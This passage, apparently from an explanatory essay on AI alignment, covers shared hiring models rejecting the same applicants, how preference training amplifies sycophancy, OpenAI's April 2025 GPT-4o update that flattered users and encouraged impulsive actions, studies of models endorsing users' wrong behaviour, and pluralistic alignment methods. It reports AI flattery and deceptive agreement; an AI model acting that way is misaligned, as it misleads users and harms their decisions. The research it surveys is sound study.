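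The results for race are less certain. GPT-4o's ratings of stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings for gender, but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. The method also keeps the user's message the same, so it cannot detect whether people who write in a different dialect get worse answers.

### Ten employers, one model

Even a model with no bias against any group can harm individuals if many employers use it, because they may all reject the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* gives the example of HireVue, whose hiring software had 700 client companies in 2021. The paper measures this effect, which it calls outcome homogenisation, by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent.

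Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the decisions are independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If all ten employers use the same model with the same criteria, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all, so 30% of applicants get no interview anywhere. That is about 51,000 times the share under independent decisions. The table adds two cases in which some employers share a model and the rest decide independently.

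| Employers sharing a model | Applicants rejected by all ten |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006% |
| Five | 0.07% |
| Nine | 9% |
| All ten | 30% |

The average applicant gets three rejections in every case, but sharing a model changes how those rejections are distributed. A single employer that decides independently would interview most of the excluded applicants.

Real decisions are never fully independent, because some applicants are unqualified and human recruiters share prejudices too. The ratio therefore exaggerates what a shared model adds. In the experiments for *Picking on the Same Person*, sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. Building different systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it.

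### When different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that buying from different companies does less to help employers avoid this problem than one might expect. The study compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with one right and three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a separate collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

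Models from the same company made more similar errors. Pairs of more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues did not compare base models with aligned ones, so their results cannot show how much of the correlation is due to alignment. The characteristics they examined explained between 34% and 62% of the variation between pairs of models. Shared preference data could explain some of the rest, but so could shared pretraining text or questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

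They also simulated hiring with 60 real CVs and 20 models. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the employers had used one model, 75% would have got none. Using different models therefore helps a great deal, but is far from equivalent to independent judgement. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates.

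A second simulation, in which each employer could hire one person and each applicant could take one job, showed some advantages of a shared model. The applicants it ranked highly received several offers and could choose among them, so people who found work got jobs they ranked higher. Employers did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, and best when they used the latest model from each company.

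Sending many applications also helped less when employers shared a model. When employers chose at random, someone who applied to 30 of them was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. With a single shared model, that person was only about twice as likely. This is fairer to people with little time to apply for jobs, but applicants whom the model ranks low gain little by applying elsewhere.

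## Training for approval and its effect on people seeking advice

After ten rejections, an applicant might ask an assistant whether her CV is any good. She would probably enjoy hearing that it is excellent but may gain more from hearing that the first page is confusing. People usually give developers their opinion of an answer when they read it, before they know whether it helped. Training on those opinions puts immediate approval ahead of accuracy and longer-term interests. In Gabriel's terms, the developer is aligning the assistant with revealed preferences. That is a choice of values, even if the developer only wanted to find out which answers were good.

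One possible result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### When training makes a model more agreeable

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The starting model agrees in a share p of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. At the optimum derived earlier, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales. Write M(agree) for the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M(correct) for the same average over its corrections. After training, the odds that the model agrees are

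[p / (1 − p)] × [M(agree) / M(correct)]

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when M(agree) > M(correct). (Shapira and colleagues' own β is the inverse of this one.)

If raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the agreeing answer a reward about 0.2 higher. A model that started out agreeing in 20% of its answers would then agree in 23% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.1, so a slight preference among raters can turn an occasional fault into the model's usual behaviour.

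When optimisation is weak, comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of answer is enough to tell which kind training will make more common. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1.0, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0.8 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, have 1.6. The agreeing answers have a lower average reward, 0.88, and at β = 1 training reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1, agreement rises to 91%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are the charming kind.

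Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are a worse problem when users rate the answers to their own messages, but they have not tested this.

Researchers tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. For factual questions on which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Since the rewards favoured the correction on most prompts, preference training does not inevitably make a model sycophantic. However, the model was told whether to agree or correct,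 so the balance could differ for answers that models give without such instructions.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users noticeably more. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

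The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

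The episode is consistent with the suspicion about people rating answers to their own messages, since those people are the ones who give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does not confirm the suspicion, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Factual errors are easier to catch than bad advice, because people can look up a fact such as the capital of Australia. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when people describe something they have done or plan to do. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable"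 and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues report that eleven AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the charts show the models 48 above that baseline, so the models' rate was probably about 87%. That rate counts only replies that explicitly took a side, which the typical model did on fewer than a third of these questions.

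The models also affirmed the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Because the posts were chosen for that verdict, the human rate is zero, and almost any second opinion would look lenient by comparison. However, Cheng and colleagues found similar results with judgements from paid online workers.

Sycophancy may be less common in ordinary use. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study in which an automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic prepared training data on guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and reports that the model's rate on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6. The company evaluated its own models, but the result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy.

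Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a critical AI. The table shows how much higher or lower people who received sycophantic replies scored on seven-point scales.

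| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first study | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second study | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

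Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the pleasure of having one's self-image confirmed. Many participants also failed to recognise the flattery and described the AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they believed the advice was impartial, their ratings would train a reward model to score flattery as good advice.

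The main weakness is that the study compared the flattering AI only with one that disapproved of what participants had done, and included no neutral version or group without AI. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from flattery making them less so.

### Later experiments with neutral and no-AI groups

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This is a reason to suspect that the critical AI produced part of the effect found by Cheng and colleagues, though it does not directly contradict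 their result, which concerned people's own behaviour.

The same team ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had twelve conversations with an assigned AI about personal matters. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects are small, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. The team found no difference in emotional well-being, intellectual humility or time spent with other people.

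An experiment on economic decisions suggests the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money or deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or decided without one. The ordinary AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposing leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to drive participants apart.

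Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. That is plausible for an investment, where the AI can add information. In a quarrel, the AI usually has only the user's side of the story, so a user who discounts the flattery may find little else to learn from.

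The two studies also differ on what users want. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three versions, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like a certain amount of flattery, and current assistants already supply it. If so, competition for users would keep sycophancy at about its current level.

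Warning people about a sycophantic AI does not seem to protect them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the AI, but it did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Warnings about politically biased writing assistants failed in much the same way.

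### Which values the advice favours

An assistant can avoid flattery and still steer people towards some values over others. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, such as whether to move to a city for a more fulfilling life or stay in a small town for stability. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values into four families. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to choose an option. Each family's score is the average of its win rates against the other three families.

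All three models favoured "benevolence and connection" least. "Exploration and growth" ranked first, though not significantly ahead of "achievement and impact". The order was broadly similar in every forum. This worries Chen and colleagues because advice given to so many people could gradually change how they weigh a career against a friendship.

The study did not compare the models' choices with those of people or base models, so it cannot show that the models undervalue connection or that alignment made them do so. Forced choices may also be a poor way to predict the advice models actually give. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked models which values their advice should encourage and then had them write the advice. The advice matched the stated values better than chance, but not closely. For instance, GPT-4o often endorsed benevolence, but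 its advice reflected that stance little better than random labels would have.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) classified written replies by whether they comfort or challenge the person, and by whether they help the person see the situation realistically and decide for themselves. Among replies that give this help, a "Healer" comforts and a "Stoic" challenges. Among those that don't, an "Enabler" comforts and a "Doomer" challenges. A "Technician" gives neutral, practical guidance.

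Across 1,280 Reddit situations, 46% of popular human replies were Healers, compared with between 91% and nearly 100% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing "persona collapse". The size of the gap varied with other AI judges, but the models always had a higher share of Healers than people did. This is a milder fault than sycophancy because a Healer's comfort is constructive by definition, but it fails people who needed a challenge or a plain answer. It is compatible with the preference for growth, since an assistant can be reassuring in tone and still recommend the move to the city.

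Post-training seems to cause much of the reassurance. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Healers made up 27% of the base model's replies, 70% after supervised fine-tuning, 78% after DPO and 74% in the finished version. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, therefore mattered more than the preference stage (DPO), which is usually considered the most likely cause.

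Training the finished model to imitate human replies restored the variety but made the advice worse. When a person had constructively challenged someone, the imitating models responded as Doomers 57% to 68% of the time. In blind rankings, 178 people with experience of giving advice placed each imitating model above the original only about a quarter of the time.

The researchers got better results when they had the model write its own replies, trained it on those closest to the human approach, and then rewarded quality. A second group of 159 raters ranked this version above the original 56% of the time for longer-term help, but only 49.5% of the time for what the person would want to hear now. A developer who measured only immediate preference would have seen no improvement. However, the raters also judged the new version's replies somewhat more likely to cause harm. They were also predicting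 how the replies would affect strangers, not reporting what had helped them.

### Who is most affected

The experiments have not found that lonely people are more susceptible than others. In the three-week trial, the main effects were no larger for participants with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more initial trust in AI advice. Cheng and colleagues found that their effects held across demographic groups and personalities, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. There were a few exceptions, such as one of the studies of imagined conflicts, where flattery did more to convince people who already had a positive attitude to AI. Differences between groups are harder to detect than an overall effect, so the studies may have missed smaller ones.

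There is much less evidence on young people. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talked to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", but this doesn't show that those conversations harmed them. The three-week trial included only adults.

The evidence on people in acute distress comes mainly from lawsuits and press reports. Families have sued OpenAI and the companion service Character.AI over teenagers' suicides. Such cases can show in detail what a chatbot wrote, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have come to harm anyway. Surveys also link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, though anxious people may turn to AI more. Researchers cannot ethically assign a suicidal teenager to a flattering chatbot, and Cheng and colleagues designed their experiments to minimise risk to participants,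 so the modest effects in those experiments are no reason to dismiss the severe cases.

### Whether a sterner model would be paternalistic

Warmth and respect for people's choices are values too, and a model that lectured its users would impose someone else's values on them. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that "a single default can't capture every preference". What counts as a "correct" answer is also open to dispute. The preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) notes that its human replies probably reflect American norms, and that ideal behaviour will vary between people and cultures. A model trained to urge apologies would serve some users badly, such as a woman whose husband blames her for his temper.

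This is a good argument against a model that scolds, and the failure of the imitating models in Kumar and colleagues' study supports it. The argument is weaker as a defence of sycophancy, because warmth does not require agreement. When Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and content of the replies, a friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. A developer could therefore keep the friendly tone and drop the automatic endorsement.

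Respect for a person's choices also depends on what she knows when she chooses. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which left users with less to base a decision on. As one remedy, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask questions before it validates anything. If it asks a woman what her husband would say about their argument, it isn't taking his side or telling her what to do.

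## Ways to serve people with different values, and what they cost

When an assistant asks a woman about her husband before advising her, her answers may reveal her values as well as details of her marriage. The assistant's developer has to decide how much those values should change the advice. Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for the wider problem of designing models to serve people with different values.

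### Three ways to answer a contested question

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three forms of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all reasonable answers to a question, or one reply that combines them. (The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.) A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular view on request. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

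The table shows how each might respond when someone asks whether assisted dying should be legal. The example uses a hypothetical population in which 60% would say yes, 30% would say no, and 10% would say they are unsure.

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Overton | "Supporters say that dying people should be able to end their suffering. Some opponents fear pressure on disabled patients, and others believe that doctors must never end a life." |
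| Steerable, after a request for a Catholic view | "No. Life is not ours to end, and we owe the dying pain relief and company." |
| Distributional | "Yes, with safeguards" in 60 of 100 conversations, "No" in 30 and "I am not sure" in 10 |

Someone who asks the distributional model once gets a single answer, usually the majority's, and cannot tell that other people got different ones. That may be fine for a researcher simulating a survey, but Peter and Devlin consider it unsuitable for voting advice because every voter should see a range of views. They prefer steering for video game characters, since each character should keep to its own perspective.

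*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the distributional form as

P(model gives y | x, g) ≈ P(person gives y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the group whose views the model should match. Someone still has to choose g. The general public, doctors and terminally ill people might each split differently on assisted dying, and a survey can only estimate each group's split.

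Current assistants may be closest to the Overton form, because their longer replies often mention several views, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. One earlier system used a separate model for each community and another model to summarise those models' outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model with RLHF to present several perspectives.

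### Keeping an 80/20 split

The distributional form is the hardest to reconcile with ordinary preference training, which exaggerates majorities. Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which combines two quantities:

KL(π, π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy, which is higher when the trained model spreads its answers more evenly. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the trained model gives answers that the starting model considered unlikely. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy a weight of its own, α, and maximises

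average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π₀)

If a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best point is now

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)]^(β/α) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

When α equals β, this is the formula for ordinary training. When α is 1, an 80/20 split among raters stays 80/20 if the starting model gave both answers equally often, because the split is no longer raised to a higher power. The table shows the result for other values of α, with β fixed at 0.1.

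| α | Starting model gave A half the time | Starting model gave A a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | about a million to one | about 120,000 to one |
| 0.5 | 94/6 | 91/9 |
| 1 | 80/20 | 76/24 |
| 2 | 67/33 | 64/36 |

A developer could also keep the 80/20 split by raising β to 1 in ordinary training, but only if the starting model gave both answers equally often. If it gave A 10% of the time, the trained model would give A only 31% of the time, even though most raters prefer it. Separating the two weights lets the developer keep the minority's answer without tying the model so closely to its starting point.

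The usual way to get more variety from a DPO model is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. Slocum and colleagues compared Soft Preference Learning with this approach on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that it gave a better balance of variety and quality on all nine pairs of measures. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO model's stories about a doctor broke down into invented words and bits of computer code, while the stories from Soft Preference Learning stayed readable.

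Increasing variety still lowered quality eventually. Soft Preference Learning worked best with α between β and 1, where the model still exaggerates the majority's preferences, so full proportionality meant some loss of quality. One reason may be that keeping minority preferences also keeps careless ratings. In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, while Soft Preference Learning did better on the hardest ones, provided the model could make many attempts.

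Developers can also change which answers they compare in training. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. Training then favours the most unusual of the high-scoring answers over the most ordinary of the low-scoring ones. When asked to invent people before this training, Llama 3.1 named more than a tenth of them Astrid. The method made names, birthplaces and jobs 45.6% more varied than DPO did, with no loss of measured quality. This variety is useful for fiction, but an unusual answer about assisted dying may not reflect a view that any minority holds.

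### Setting the mix of views directly

Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which lets the developer choose the proportions of views in the model's answers instead of taking them from the raters, as Soft Preference Learning does. An AI judge places each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing views, and training penalises the model when its mix of answers differs from the developer's target.

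In theory, the method changes only how often each view appears. Among the answers that express one view, the relative frequencies stay as ordinary RLHF would set them. If γ is the weight of the new penalty, the odds of view A over view B become

[odds under RLHF]^(β/(β+γ)) × [target odds]^(γ/(β+γ))

Dierking and colleagues used weights equivalent to β = 0.01 and γ = 1. With these weights, if 80% of raters prefer A, the starting model is evenly balanced, and the developer sets a target of 80/20, the formula gives about 94/6. That is far better for the minority than ordinary RLHF, which would almost eliminate its view. It misses the target because the reward already includes the majority's preference, so an 80/20 target counts that preference twice. The developer would have to aim for 50/50 to get 80/20. A larger γ would bring the result closer to the developer's target.

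Two preliminary trials tested the method on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each trial rewarded one side of one cultural scale and set a balanced target on another. The share of answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% in one trial and from 82% to 91% in the other. On the scale with a target, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67, so the models moved towards the chosen mix without reaching it. Dierking and colleagues report the stances of the answers but not their quality, so any loss of quality is unknown.

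Neither target gave any weight to neutral answers, and in the second trial the share of neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%. A similar target for assisted dying would replace even-handed replies with a mixture of one-sided ones. The method also matches the target across all relevant questions together, so a model could always support assisted dying as long as its answers to other questions leaned the other way.

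Another approach starts from the finding that base models are better than assistants at matching a range of answers, but worse at following instructions. To address this, Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, uses Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on more than 40 datasets where it must infer the right spread of answers from examples. Sorensen reports that this improved both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism.

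### Asking for more variety

Prompting needs no additional training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." Asking for one joke tends to produce the most typical one, while asking for five also brings out some less typical ones. On a political question, though, users could mistake the model's guessed probabilities for survey results.

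Asking for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a simple request for many answers at once. On one set of questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, the simple request scored 92.8% for coverage with GPT-4o, and the original verbalized-sampling prompt scored 77.6%. Much of that gap seems to come from where the instruction was placed, because verbalized sampling scored 87.2% when the instruction was moved from the system prompt to the user's message. With that placement, it did slightly better than the simple request on a small Llama model.

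Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain prompt and five alternatives. One alternative told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else. All five alternatives made the embeddings of the answers more varied on most measures.

The effect on ideas was less clear. In the plain condition, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that an AI judge could classify. The two strongest prompts reduced this share to about 35%, but the judge could classify fewer of their answers. The effective number of ideas rose from about 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not establish whether the metaphors were good.

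These techniques help only people who know to use them. Someone who has never met the case against assisted dying may not realise the assistant left it out. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a company could put such instructions in its system prompt, so users would not have to ask. That would reach everyone, but the company would then decide when people get variety and when they get the usual answer.

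### Asking the public

Peter and Devlin review several projects that try to give other people a say in those decisions. In one, Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans contributed to a set of principles for Anthropic's models. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's principles overlapped little with its own constitution, but it adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models.

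The PRISM dataset instead records which AI answers 1,500 English speakers preferred. Because it keeps individual preferences, researchers can study disagreement or train models for particular users without reducing everyone's views to one list of rules. Such a dataset changes a product only if a developer trains on it. Stanford teaching slides list PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, as ways to test whether a model adapts to information about its user.

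In every project that Peter and Devlin reviewed, participants were consulted but could not decide how the final model would behave. Critics they cite argue that these consultations can give companies political legitimacy while leaving them in control. Recruiting more varied raters has a similar weakness, because paid raters tend to prioritize what they think the client wants over their own opinions.

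Peter and Devlin would rather let some communities align models themselves. A community could train a small add-on that adjusts a shared model's weights, and license the add-on to companies. If a game studio wrote a demeaning storyline about the community, the community could withdraw the studio's licence. Members who disagreed with the community's version could make their own.

This gives people real power, since they can refuse. But many communities lack the money and skills to train an add-on, and someone would have to decide who speaks for the group. The underlying shared model would also have values built into it. Peter and Devlin don't recommend the same arrangement for voting advice, because separate models for each party could deepen divisions. They suggest that public institutions or other trusted bodies run any voting advice service, with parties and citizens helping to design it.

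### When cultural training makes everyone agree

A model can match a country's average more closely and still represent its people badly. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then told the models to answer as particular people, described by country, age, sex, class and other details. Agreement with the real people's answers improved for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

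The models also distinguished less between cultures after training. On a diversity score, which measures how much answers differ between people from different countries, real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. One version of Google's Gemma 2 gained about two points of agreement, but its diversity score fell from 17.5 to 0.5.

This score compares people across countries, so it does not directly measure disagreement within one, but another result bears on that. Real people chose an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the trained models chose between 1.1 and 1.7. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer must also erase most differences among Nigerians or among Americans. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models always chose "Do not trust very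 much". About 27% of real respondents gave that answer, and 54% said they trusted such people somewhat.

This flattening can be avoided. Skobelev and colleagues brought small models close to human levels of variety by training them on survey answers. The two teams used different data and measures, so it is unclear why their results differ. Developers should at least measure variety as well as average agreement, because average agreement can rise even as variety falls.

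### Country labels and stereotypes

Many developers would tell a model where the user lives rather than retrain it for each culture. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared three ways of using that information, with 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. They told the model the user's country, told it to answer as someone from that country, or asked it to predict what such a person would say. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to those of real people, on a scale from 0 to 1.

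| Model | User's country | Playing a person | Predicting a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The models' original answers were between 0.31 and 0.37 away from people's, so even the best prompt removed only about a fifth of the distance. Naming the user's country changed GPT-5.4's answers by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer to people's answers. It also isn't obvious that the answers should have changed, since a user from Egypt isn't necessarily asking for the answer a typical Egyptian would give.

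The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and small on trust in institutions and democracy. Models might produce this pattern if they rely on well-known generalisations about countries. Wedgwood and colleagues did not test that explanation, but they cite earlier research in which prompts about nationality produced stereotyped reasons. A model that moved closer to the Egyptian average could give a secular Egyptian a worse answer.

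People's own judgements may be a better guide than their demographics. Sorensen inferred short descriptions of individuals' values from their ratings, then grouped people with similar descriptions. These groups predicted people's ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups did. But an assistant would need to collect such ratings from its users, which raises privacy questions.

A model that adapts more accurately to a user's values could also confirm the user's beliefs more effectively. ChatGPT's memory already moved its election answers slightly towards the user's own party, and people tend to rate flattering advice highly. Peter and Devlin therefore advise against tailoring voting advice to a user's politics. The risk is smaller when users choose the perspective themselves, especially if they can ask for one they reject.

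### Which views to leave out

Every form of pluralism requires deciding which views to exclude. An Overton model needs a definition of "reasonable", which Sorensen and colleagues admit is hard to give. If the definition is too broad, the model presents a fringe claim as one side of a real debate, and if it is too narrow, the model leaves a minority's view out of answers that seem complete. A steerable model needs limits on the views it will argue for.

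A developer who matches a model's answers to a population's views still has to make judgments, even though a survey supplies the proportions. The developer must first decide which questions are matters of opinion. Otherwise, if 5% of people believed that a safe vaccine was deadly, the model would tell one user in twenty not to take it. On questions of opinion, the developer must still decide whether the model should repeat, say, racist views in proportion to their popularity.

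Some questions, such as whether legal assisted dying puts pressure on disabled patients, involve both values and evidence. Whichever form of pluralism a developer chooses, the model should not change its account of the evidence to suit the user.

### The case for one shared default

These difficulties are a reason to keep a shared default. Most users don't state their perspective, and guessing it from their name or country risks stereotyping them. A shared default also lets neighbours who disagree about a ballot measure start from the same information. Outsiders can test it and publish what they find, whereas testing personalised versions would require access to users' accounts, as the Princeton study of ChatGPT's memory did.

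Consistency can be worth some loss of variety. Peter and Devlin suggest that the narrower range of answers caused by RLHF could be useful in voting advice, because voters who ask the same question should get comparable answers. A public service might reasonably prefer one carefully checked account of each party's policy to twenty newly generated ones.

The main objection to a shared default is that one company's choices reach a great many people, and a biased default would mislead them all in the same direction. Users can correct for this only if they can override the default and know that they can. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. On assisted dying, the equivalent would be an even-handed answer that offers to make the full case for either side. The developer would have to test both the default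 and the model's ability to depart from it.
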